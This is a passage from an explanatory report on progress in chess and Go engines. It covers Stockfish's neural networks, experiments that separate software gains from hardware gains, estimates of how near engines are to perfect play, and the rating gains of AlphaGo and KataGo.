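Hisayori Noda adapted NNUE to Stockfish, and version 12 included it in September 2020. Computer Chess Index measured the gain at 90 to 168 points. Stockfish at first kept its handwritten evaluation for lopsided positions. In version 16.1, released in 2024, its developers removed the handwritten evaluation and added a smaller network for positions that are easily decided.

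Stockfish's developers have improved its neural networks by changing their inputs and training. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. It also added correction history, a search feature that adjusts evaluations using patterns found earlier in the same search. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 18's networks trained on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed the smaller network, which had performed poorly in some positions. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

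Leela's large network is too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but in training it has to score each position only once. Stockfish's small network then learns to approximate those scores with a tiny fraction of the computation. Part of AlphaZero's advantage reached Stockfish through this training data. Stockfish's developers called Leela's open data essential in the notes to version 17. They also estimated that a user moving from version 14 to 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

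### Separating software from hardware

The simplest way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old and new programs on the same computer. Grace did this in 2013 using CCRL's ratings for the engine Rybka. Version 1.1, the best engine of early 2006, had 2892 points and version 4.1 had 3102, a gain of 210 points from software. Almost all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008, so Grace warned against projecting the rate forward. She also considered Levy and Newborn's argument that deeper search from faster hardware explained the whole rise between 1978 and 1989, but found it implausible that software had contributed nothing. Across the six fields in her report, which ranged from chess to factoring large numbers, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

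*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) tested a modern chess program at the speed of old computers. Michael Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, started with Stockfish 8, which has a CCRL rating of 3302 when it examines about 17.5 million positions a move. He played it against a copy with half the time, kept halving the time, and subtracted the rating points lost at each step. At 68,000 positions a move, its rating was still about 2800. From benchmarks of old processors, he concluded that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a good home computer of 1997. PC programs actually reached that level around 2006, so better software gave about the same gain as ten years of hardware progress.

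In an earlier version, Hippke found a lead of about 15 years because he used a general measure of processor speed instead of chess benchmarks. His figures suggest that 1997 may be too late. In his benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, enough to reach Kasparov's level at about 14 seconds a move. Both dates assume that CCRL's ratings match human ones. The program also had more memory than a home computer of the time, though Hippke thought this made little difference.

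In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a single comparison like this can't give the whole answer, because programmers write each engine for the computers of its day. Some changes are plain improvements, while others are adaptations to faster machines and would have been useless on slow ones. He offered a prize for two experiments. One would find how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine on the old hardware, and the other how much computing power the old engine needs to match the new one on modern hardware.

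Christiano suggested Fritz as the old engine for comparing software and hardware gains. Fritz won the 1995 world computer championship on a 90 MHz Pentium, ahead of a prototype of Deep Blue (Game AI Forum, *8th World Computer Chess Championship*). Christiano later used Hippke's runs to estimate that a modern program could have won that title with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. Better hardware had cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. At the level of play reached by 2015, software mattered more, because the old program could hardly get that strong on any amount of hardware.

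Some replies to Christiano questioned the experiment. One commenter argued that chess is a poor guide to other software because its long, steady record is unusual. Another objected that neural networks owe their strength to training, which old computers could not have done. Christiano had already proposed excluding any knowledge that would have taken too much computing power to produce at the time, and Hippke used Stockfish 8, which has no neural network.

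Hippke ran Rebel 6, a 1990s program, on modern hardware against Stockfish, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't calculate a rating difference. He then found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, while good desktop computers became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. That eightfold increase raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

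Hippke credited computing power with 30% to 50% of the progress by dividing hardware's 189-point gain by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on CCRL and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software. The total gain is the gap plus the 189 points, which makes hardware's share 23% to 33%. Counting in doublings gives a similar share, 38%, because software's 32-fold gain is five doublings and hardware's eightfold gain is three. All of these games lasted 30 seconds a side or less, and the shares could differ in slower games.

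### The Fruit match

In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), a thread on a computer-chess forum, Roman Zhukov matched Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005, against a Stockfish from April 2020, before it had a neural network. Both ran on one core of the same processor, but Fruit had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move, about a thousand times as much as Stockfish's 8 seconds plus 0.04. Stockfish won 52 of the 100 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo points. With so few games, the true lead could be anywhere from about 100 to 210.

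Fruit examined 275 million positions per move, against Stockfish's 187,000, but searched only about two levels deeper on average (18.6 against 16.3). Each extra level multiplied Fruit's work by about 2.8 and Stockfish's by 2.1, compared with 5.9 for perfect alpha-beta search without selective methods. These figures are rough because engines count depth differently, but they show how much Stockfish's search left out. Zhukov noted that at three minutes per move, Stockfish's 187,000 positions correspond to about 1,000 per second, not far above the 700 of a leading program on a 1975 mainframe.

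The match came up again in a forum dispute. In *The future of computer chess*, mclane (2025) proposed counting an improvement as software progress only if it fit into the 64 kilobytes of an early chess computer, and as hardware progress otherwise. syzygy replied that by this logic the programmers of the 1980s had an unfair advantage over Alan Turing in 1948.

Christopher Whittington, who writes chess programs, had a better objection. He argued that large memories and great speed made new kinds of programming possible, so most of the software gain should be credited to hardware. His point about memory doesn't apply to this match, because Stockfish's table of stored positions took only 8 megabytes and Fruit's took 256, and a computer of 2005 could easily have held both. Fruit also wasn't running far outside the conditions its author wrote it for, because single-core speed had risen less than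 tenfold since 2005, by syzygy's estimate.

Whittington's argument is stronger for how engines were developed than for how they play. Even syzygy agreed that the internet and the ability to play many fast games had made the progress possible. Another post in *The future of computer chess* likewise says that neural networks would not have become practical without graphics cards.

### How much came from each

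*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) gives computing power a larger role than these experiments do, attributing to it 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But programs and computers improved over the same years, so a statistical analysis of past results can easily credit one with gains from the other. Experiments that hold one of them fixed are more reliable for chess after 2006.

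The table compares the software gain in each experiment with the hardware gain over the same period, both as multiples of computing power.

| Comparison | Software gain | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016), at the 1995 level of play | about 50 times | far more than 1,000 times |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) and Stockfish (2020) | more than 1,000 times | under 10 times per core |
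| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | about 32 times | about 8 times |

Hardware mattered more until engines passed the best humans, and software has mattered more since. The Fruit comparison understates hardware's contribution because home computers also gained extra cores after 2005. On the Swedish list, about 165 of the 656 points gained between 2006 and 2020, or a quarter, came from new computers. A fair estimate is that faster computers contributed between a quarter and two fifths of the total rise in playing strength since engines passed the best humans. Software accounts for the 700 to 950 points gained on the lists with fixed hardware.

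Dividing that part between ideas and testing is harder, because nearly every idea in Stockfish since 2013 has had to pass Fishtest. The rating lists allow a rough estimate. CCRL's leading engine gained about 35 points a year from 2006 to 2013 and 45 a year from 2013 to 2019, before NNUE. On CEGT's list the rate rose from 40 to 53. If Fishtest caused the whole increase in rate, it added 60 to 75 points over those six years, or about a quarter of the gain. That may be too low, because gains might have slowed without it, or too high, because Houdini and Komodo, rather than Stockfish, led the lists for part of that time.

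Testing at scale also depends on cheap computing power. A typical Fishtest game allows each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second a move, so testing one small change over 15,000 games would take one modern core about five days. Searching the same number of positions on the 75 MHz Pentium in Hippke's benchmarks would take about three years. Programmers of the 1990s might have thought of many of the same changes, but they could not have run enough games to find out which ones worked.

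## Are chess engines close to perfect play?

From the normal starting position, the best chess engines are probably within about 200 rating points of perfect play. They draw so often that even a perfect opponent would struggle to get further ahead of them. They still make mistakes, which show up when testers start games from positions where one side is close to winning. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody knows the perfect move in most positions with more than seven pieces.

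### How draws cap ratings

A small advantage in chess is usually not enough to win, so a weaker player who defends well can still collect half points. Those half points limit the stronger player's lead. Suppose an engine scores at least 25% against any opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. The opponent then scores at most 75%, and the Elo formula gives the largest possible lead, d:

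0.75 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

10^(d/400) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

d = 400 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 191

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings and cheating, argues in University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), that no player can have a rating beyond the 3800s. He calls a program top-class if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best current programs meet this standard with two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move, as long as they vary their moves a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew the program's replies in advance could steer it towards positions it misplays. In the Elo rating system, a player expected to score 25% is rated about 191 points below the opponent. Regan rounds this to 200 and adds it to the rating of Stockfish 17, which was in the 3600s.

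The more games the engine can draw, the lower the cap:

| Games drawn (the rest lost) | Engine's score | Opponent's largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 798 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 80% | 40% | 70 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |

The top row shows the case used in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012). If a player rated 2800, such as Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, that opponent's rating would be just under 3600.

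The 25% score is the weak step, because no perfect opponent exists to test it against. Other estimates imply a much lower score. In Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years*, a forum thread from 2024, a contributor extrapolated from draw rates that a player becomes unbeatable at a rating of around 4200. Stockfish was then rated about 3640, so it would draw only about one game in 13 against such a player.

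The best available evidence supports Regan's claim. The Stockfish project's *Useful data* page includes results from about 72,000 one-minute games between Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024). Starting from balanced openings, Stockfish 14 scored 40%, which puts it 72 Elo points behind. To hold Stockfish 17 below 25%, a perfect player would need a lead more than two and a half times as large. That lead would be even harder to reach at two hours a game, because longer games produce more draws. But engines may share blind spots that only a perfect player would exploit, so results between them can't prove the claim.

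### Regan's estimates from the quality of moves

Regan has also estimated the rating of perfect play from players' moves. He uses an engine to estimate the average value that players at each rating lose per move, then draws a line through the results. The rating where the line reaches zero loss is his estimate for a player who makes no errors.

His formula from 2012 was:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

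He fitted it to games from 2006 to 2009 between players rated 2200 to 2700. The strongest group lost about 0.057 of a pawn per move and the weakest about 0.088. The estimate of 3571 is therefore almost 900 points above the best players in the data. The engine that graded the moves was no stronger than those players. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) puts its strength at 2650 to 2700 at the search depth used.

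Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) used much more data, with almost three million positions from 48,416 games, and two stronger engines, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7. The analysis with each engine put the rating of perfect play at 3200 at most. The engines' own ratings on the CCRL list were 3337 and 3354, above that estimated maximum.

Regan had also found that strong grandmasters lose about twice as much value per move when they are three quarters of a pawn ahead as they do in level positions. He corrected for this by scaling down the errors made in lopsided positions, which raised the estimate from 3200 to about 3400. The lines with and without the correction both fitted the data almost perfectly, so the quality of the fit did not reveal that a reasonable choice of method could change the estimate by 200 points. Regan acknowledged this, noting that he could have stopped at 3200.

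Regan estimated the rating of perfect play by extending a line through human errors far past the strongest human. A reader objected that this method finds the rating of the engine doing the grading, because a player who always made that engine's preferred moves would have no errors. Regan agreed that the figure estimates perfect play only as the engine judges it. But he added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the estimate, and they should have raised it if the line simply found the engine's rating. Because the line extends so far past the human data, the estimate probably matches neither the engine's rating nor a perfect player's.

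His 2025 notes add several estimates that disagree even more:

| Data and measure | Estimated rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024, average error, straight line | 3193 |
| January 2025, average error, curved line | about 3500 |
| Online blitz games, average error | over 4600 |
| Share of moves that match the engine's first choice | over 5000 |

Regan gives reasons to lower the two highest figures. The blitz estimate uses Chess.com ratings, which run at least 200 points above FIDE's, and faster play lowers move quality by the equivalent of about 600 more, which brings 4600 down to about 3800. The figure over 5000 assumes that a perfect player would match the engine's first choice every time, but strong engines agree with each other on only about 75% of moves. Reading the line at 75% instead gives a rating between 3500 and 4000, which Regan calls the reasonable range.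 A rating of 5000 is also hard to believe because it implies that Stockfish 17 would draw only about one game in a thousand against a perfect player.

Regan warns that his tools become less precise above a rating of about 3100. To analyse so many games, he limits the grading engine's time and depth, which leaves its strength at roughly 3100 to 3200. He hasn't measured this formally, but the engine scored over 75% against a version of the program Toga II rated about 2900. When players are stronger than the grading engine, it counts some of their better moves as errors, so the differences between them are lost in noise. The tools can still usually distinguish a person's moves from a computer's. The range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play rests mainly on the argument from draws.

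### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Draws also make it hard to tell engines apart. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, Stockfish and other top engines draw nearly every game against rivals of similar strength if they start from a balanced opening and have enough time. In the FAQ's example match, one engine won 19 games, lost 2 and drew 79, but its score of 58.5% implies a lead of only 60 Elo points.

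This is why testers prefer unbalanced openings, which favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. On Stockfish's evaluation scale, a score of 0 means an almost certain draw between equal engines, while a score of +1 means a 50% chance of winning, as measured in one-minute games. Unbalanced openings work because a slightly better move near +1 can turn a draw into a win.

In 2019, Pohl tested how much the choice of openings matters by having the same seven engines play 2,100 games with each of eight sets of openings (Pohl, 2025). The draw rate ranged from 27.0% with a set that Pohl built to avoid draws to 51.9% with a standard set. The gap between the best and worst engines was 448 points with Pohl's set, about 150 more than with ordinary ones. The engines ranked in the same order with all eight sets.

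Openings can reduce draws without favouring either side. In another of Pohl's tests, three engines drew 37.9% of their games from positions that Komodo scored as within 0.09 pawns of equal, compared with 61.3% from the standard set. The gap between the best and worst engines was also wider, at 204 points instead of 114.

Many testers also count game pairs, the two games from one opening, instead of single games. An engine wins a pair if it scores more than one point out of two. The one-minute games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 show the effect of both methods:

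| | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by Stockfish 17 | 13,475 | 30,376 |
| Tied pairs | 22,234 | 5,269 |
| Pairs won by Stockfish 14 | 131 | 195 |
| Lead in Elo points | 72 | 164 |
| Lead on the game-pair scale | 205 | 221 |

Stockfish's developers calculate the last row as:

lead = 100 × log₁₀((2 × W₂ + W₁) / (2 × L₂ + L₁))

W₂ is the number of pairs in which the newer engine won both games, and W₁ the number in which it won one and drew one. L₂ and L₁ count the same results for the older engine. Tied pairs don't appear in the formula, so draws can't shrink the lead much. Switching to unbalanced openings more than doubled the Elo lead but raised the game-pair lead by only 8%.

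A rating point from unbalanced openings therefore means something different from one from balanced openings. Stockfish 17's lead of 164 points correctly predicts its 72% score from unbalanced openings, but it scores only 60% from balanced ones. In the thread that Banks started, another contributor complained that Pohl's list no longer measures regular chess strength. That description is fair, but the list still ranks engines correctly and detects improvements that a list with balanced openings would miss.

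A cap of the same size may apply with unbalanced openings. In the 27,000 half-hour games that Stockfish 19 played in Pohl's trials, White started with the advantage and won 36.4%, while Black won only 40 games. An engine that never loses from the better side scores at least half a point out of two in each pair of games, or 25%. If Stockfish 19 could also avoid losing from the better side against a perfect player, the cap on Pohl's list would be 191 points above its 3905, or just under 4100.

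### Returns to thinking time

If engines were close to perfect, extra thinking time would improve their play little. Tests show that the gains from extra time shrink as engines get better, but how much they shrink depends on how testers measure them.

Older tests on the *Useful data* page started from balanced openings. When one copy of Stockfish had one minute a game and another had eight, the copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. That is a lead of 218 Elo points, or 73 for each doubling of time. At 10 seconds a game, the project measured the gain from eight times as long in two steps. Eight processors beat one by 327 points, and one processor with eight times as long beat the eight by another 66, for a total of 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

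Newer versions also gain less from extra time than older ones at the same speed. In games of about 5 seconds a side from unbalanced openings, 20% more time added 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15, with errors of 4 to 7 points. The drop was similar with one set of balanced openings and smaller with another. Pohl found that at three minutes a game, 30% more time added 20 points to the engine Torch 3, or about 53 points per doubling, even with openings that reduce draws.

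The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 separate the effect of draws from a real decline, because the same two programs played under every condition. Stockfish 17 kept the basic time limit, while the testers gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times as long. The table shows the average share of its deficit that Stockfish 14 made up per doubling of its time, over three doublings.

| Openings and scale | Starting from 10 seconds a game | Starting from one minute a game |
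|---|---|---|
| Balanced, Elo | 41 | 21 |
| Unbalanced, Elo | 61 | 39 |
| Balanced, game pairs | 64 | 52 |
| Unbalanced, game pairs | 67 | 57 |

With balanced openings and ordinary Elo points, the value of a doubling fell by half between the fast and slow games. On the game-pair scale it fell by only 15% to 19%, so draws caused most of the apparent decline, and the rest is probably real. Kaufman (2021) went further in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*, saying that when a rating counts only wins and losses, the value of a doubling does not shrink with longer games and may even grow. The game-pair results support his general idea but still show a modest decline.

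In the same matches, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it at 10 seconds a game, and would have needed about 16 times as long at one minute. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at eight times with Stockfish 17 still ahead. The newer engine's advantage in thinking time therefore more than doubled, while its Elo lead from balanced openings fell by a third, from 108 points to 72. Part of the growth in the time advantage comes from falling returns, since the older engine needs more doublings of thinking time when each adds less strength. But the game-pair lead also grew, from 155 to 205.

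### Endgame tablebases

Chess engines can be compared directly with perfect play only in positions with up to seven pieces, because endgame tablebases store the result of perfect play for all of them. According to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), it is impossible to estimate how close engines are to perfect play except in these endings.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the positions in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, except those where every move leads to the same result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Taking longer to win did not count. They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one, testing each with and without a search of 400 positions.

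The table gives the combined mistake rates for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all.

| | Network alone | With a search of 400 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 1 in 10 | 1 in 120 |
| Strong network | 1 in 430 | 1 in 29,000 |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings or in rook against rook. More than half of its 714 remaining mistakes came in endings where each side had one pawn.

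A short search occasionally led the program to a worse move. In one pawn ending, the network alone found the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 positions switched to a king move that only draws. The program returned to the winning move after about 2,700 positions. In another ending, it had to search about 12,000 positions to find a win. At AlphaZero's speed of about 60,000 positions a second, the program would rarely make such errors in a real game.

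*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later tested Stockfish as well, and added more four-piece endings and a 1% sample of six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the mistakes were crude. In endings with a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions it misplayed.

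These figures are weak evidence of how well Stockfish plays at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered, and Stockfish depends on search much more than Leela does. When the engines searched 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed, in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried this.

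A better test of Stockfish in real games is to let it look up perfect moves during play, using tablebases that cover positions with up to six pieces. In 10-second games, versions 6 to 11 gained about 15 Elo points from this. Version 12, the first with a neural network, gained 7, and version 15 gained 2.7, with an error of 1.4. By 2022, perfect knowledge of these endings added almost nothing to Stockfish's strength, even when it had only a fraction of a second per move. This doesn't show that Stockfish is close to perfect in the middlegame, where positions have too many pieces for any tablebase.

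### Are the engines or the rating scale near a limit?

Shrinking rating gains could mean that engines are running out of room to improve, or only that draws are compressing the rating scale. Games from the same opening offer a way to check, because a position has only one result under perfect play. If two games from that position end differently, at least one contains a mistake that changed the result.

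In the one-minute games between Stockfish 14 and 17, at least 85% of the pairs from unbalanced openings contained such a mistake, as did at least 38% of those from balanced openings. Stockfish 19 and its opponents made fewer in Pohl's half-hour games. Stockfish 19 scored 55.0%, or 2,700 points more than its opponents, which is possible only if at least about a fifth of the 13,500 pairs ended in two different results. These are all minimums, because a pair with matching results can also contain mistakes. The best engines are therefore still well short of perfect in positions near the boundary between a win and a draw, even with half an hour a game.

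Other evidence suggests that improvement itself has slowed. Against its predecessor, Stockfish 16 won up to 12 times as many game pairs as it lost, Stockfish 17 up to 4.5 times, Stockfish 18 four times and Stockfish 19 more than three times. The game-pair formula, which counts every won pair alike, converts these ratios to gains of 108, 65, 60 and about 50 points. The developers' claimed Elo gains for the same releases hardly changed. The trend isn't clean, because the ratios come from the most favourable tests and the intervals between releases varied. Still, if progress had been steady and only draws had made it look slower, the pair ratios should have fallen less than the Elo gains, but they fell faster.

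Both explanations are probably partly right, with draws accounting for more of the shrinkage in games from balanced openings. If Stockfish could already draw 80% of its games against a perfect player from such openings, it could gain only 70 more rating points there. At recent rates, rating lists that use balanced openings would then flatten within a few years, even if engines kept finding better moves.

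## How much stronger did Go programs become after beating the top professionals?

The rating of the best Go program rose by about 1,400 points in the 19 months after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. KataGo, a free Go program, gained 700 to 1,000 points between June 2019 and June 2020. Chess engines gained only 35 to 48 points per year after passing the world champions. The Go figures are probably too high because they come from games between closely related programs. KataGo's gains also shrank as its training went on.

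Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points in compensation. The Go teacher Nate Morse puts the fair number at about 7.5 in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*. The half point prevents draws, which limit how high ratings can rise in chess, and this is one reason rating gains in Go are so much larger.

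### The date of the crossing

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, but five games are too few to show that a program is superhuman. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo won a three-game match that May against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Grace doesn't treat that match alone as proof, so she relies on an October version that beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

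Better evidence comes from January 2017, when a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points, would win 60 in a row less than once in 20 tries. Go programs had therefore passed the best humans by January 2017, and perhaps by the match with Lee ten months earlier.

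### AlphaGo's later versions

DeepMind rated four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds a move. TPUs are Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

| Version | Known for | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
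| AlphaGo Zero | Learned without human games; announced in October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, a gain of about 900 a year, and most of that gain came in the ten months before Master's online games. The later versions also needed far fewer chips. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this reduction to better hardware at first and to better algorithms more recently.

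AlphaGo Zero's best-known result is its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee. The version that won was smaller than the one rated 5,185 in the table. It had trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, while the higher-rated version trained for about 40 days on 29 million. Each side had two hours per game. A 100–0 score doesn't give an exact rating gap, but a program less than about 600 points ahead would have less than a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row.

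Much of the gain came from the design of the neural network. AlphaGo Lee used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games and compared them using AlphaGo Zero's search. Adding shortcuts that let information skip layers raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

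The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* puts Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700, nearly 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero's. That gap would mean he wins about one game in 5,000, but the two ratings come from different pools of players, so they are not directly comparable.

### Why related programs overstate the gains

Like a new Stockfish release, a new Go program can gain less against unrelated opponents than against its predecessor. Mistakes that all the versions make give neither side an advantage in games between them, and people have since found positions where Go programs share such mistakes.

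Errors can also build up when testers link distant versions through a chain of opponents. Suppose version B scores 76% against version A, and version C scores 76% against B. Each result implies a 200-point lead, so C should lead A by 400 points and score 91% against it. If C actually scored 85%, its direct lead would be only 301 points, and the chain would overstate the gain by a third.

AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in games of two hours a side, which implies a lead of 363 rating points, close to the 327 in the fast tournament. This supports the rating gap between the two programs, but they shared an algorithm and a network design, so the result can't show how either would do against a very different opponent.

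KataGo's ratings have the same weakness. According to the developers' history of KataGo, a network rated 400 points above another might not win exactly ten games for every loss against it. They test a wide variety of networks together to avoid "rock-paper-scissors" results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Games in which the human gets a head start are a better check on KataGo's lead over people. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting with two stones on the board.

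### How KataGo cut the cost of training

David Wu created KataGo with support from the trading firm Jane Street. It learns by the same loop of search and self-play as AlphaZero.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says DeepMind deliberately avoided improvements specific to Go, to show how well a plain system could learn. That left many easy gains for others. He describes two of his own changes:

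- **Seeing the whole board.** Each layer of AlphaZero's network combined information only from neighbouring points, so news from one corner took many layers to reach another. But a fight in one corner can depend on threats elsewhere, and a player who is behind should take more risks. Wu added a way for a single layer to gather information from the whole board, which made the network much stronger.
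- **Rebalancing the training data.** A game gives feedback on hundreds of moves but has only one winner, so the network learns to choose moves faster than it learns to judge who is ahead. KataGo trains its move choice on fewer positions and uses the saved computing power to play more games.

KataGo also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board. A finished game has one winner but an owner for each of 361 points, so these predictions give the network much more to learn from. According to Jane Street, programs trained like AlphaZero play very badly when every move seems almost certain to lose, but these predictions let KataGo keep trying to lose by less. This makes it useful for games in which it gives the opponent extra stones.

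Together, the changes cut the computation needed for training by a factor of roughly 50. KataGo trained for 19 days on up to 28 graphics cards and reached the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had used thousands of cards.

### KataGo's training runs

KataGo's developers estimate that its first serious run, which lasted seven days in February 2019, ended barely above the best humans. The second run lasted 19 days in May and June 2019 and passed the first after about three and a half days. The third ran for 157 training days between December 2019 and June 2020 and passed the second after 12 to 14 days.

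KataGo's developers put the 2020 training run's final lead over the 2019 run at more than 700 points. This matches the ratings of same-size networks from the two runs, 1,645 for 2020 and 908 for 2019. The best 2020 network was twice as deep and was rated 1,919, which is 1,011 points above the 2019 network. Both sides searched the same number of positions in these games, so the deeper network's slower speed did not count against it. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points. If the deeper network ran half as fast, its lead at equal thinking time would be about 760 to 860 points.

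The table follows the best network through the 2020 run. One GPU-day is one graphics card working for a day. The ratings are on KataGo's own scale, which has no link to human ratings.

| Training days | GPU-days | Rating | Points gained per day since previous row | Points gained per doubling of GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 50 | −280 | – | – |
| 7.5 | 210 | 512 | 138 | 377 |
| 15.5 | 450 | 959 | 56 | 411 |
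| 38.5 | 1,280 | 1,293 | 15 | 220 |
| 117 | 4,890 | 1,687 | 5 | 204 |
| 157 | 6,730 | 1,919 | 6 | 503 |

The rating rose unevenly over the period in the last row. The best network gained only 3 points between days 117 and 145, while the developers tried adding data from outside the run. They then lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, and the rating rose 229 points in under two weeks. Large training steps had kept the network from settling, so its earlier rating understated what it had learned.

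KataGo's June 2019 run overtook its February run at a rating somewhere between −476 and 327. If the February network was barely superhuman, the best network of 2020 was 1,600 to 2,400 points above human level. Its lead over other programs seems to have been smaller. KataGo's developers guessed that network 272 of Leela Zero, an independent volunteer project, would rate 1,250 to 1,450 on the same scale, about 470 to 670 points below KataGo's best 2020 network.

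### The public run

In November 2020 the developers opened KataGo's training to volunteers, who generate games on their own computers. The volunteers had produced 59.7 million training games by April 2024 and 106.3 million by autumn 2026. By 2024, KataGo was winning 80% to 90% of its games against various older programs, even when they had much more computing power.

Some improvements came from the software around the network. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, posting as lightvector, credited search changes with a gain of about 75 points using the same network. Other improvements came from new network designs. One introduced in 2023 was about as strong as its much larger predecessor and ran faster, and a bigger version followed in 2024.

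In August 2026, KataGo's public training run switched to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. KataGo's developers say these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In September they reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back. By autumn, a transformer was the strongest network that KataGo's site had rated with confidence. According to the site, its ratings may be slightly too high because KataGo's networks play only one another.

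### Whether the gains slowed

KataGo's gains slowed sharply per day of training but much less per doubling of computing power. Wu (lightvector) says in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that ratings in many games grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, thinking time or model size. The 2020 run fits that rule fairly well. From day 15.5 to the end, it gained 960 points over almost four doublings of GPU-days, or about 245 per doubling.

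The same rule implies much slower progress in the public run. Volunteers have produced 17 to 19 million games a year, so each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. From April 2024 to autumn 2026, the total grew by a little over four fifths of a doubling. At 200 to 250 points per doubling, the extra games alone would have added about 170 to 210 points, or roughly 75 a year. This estimate is rough because the earlier rate was measured against computing time rather than games and included the benefit of larger networks. Better network designs probably made the actual gain larger.

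KataGo does not appear to be near perfect play on the full board. Its developers estimate that doubling its computer's speed still adds 150 to 250 rating points, whereas a nearly perfect player would gain little. Stockfish gained about 73 points per doubling when given eight times as much thinking time in one-minute chess games, but draws account for part of that difference, and KataGo searches only a few hundred positions a move in its rating games.

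A problem from a 1713 collection also showed how much KataGo could still improve. Players often call it the hardest Go problem ever composed, and KataGo's June 2019 network failed almost completely on it. Wu then trained the program for a week on 28 graphics cards, starting about 70% of its games from the problem. The retrained network proposed three new moves that changed the best known result from a 3-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points. Early human study supported the moves but did not settle whether the new result is correct.

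On the small 9 by 9 board, top programs play so close to perfectly that draws hide differences in their strength. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports a gain of up to 200 points from several months of training on that board alone, measured in fast games from varied openings. When the programs search longer, more games end in draws and the measured gap shrinks, as in chess.

### How much professionals improved

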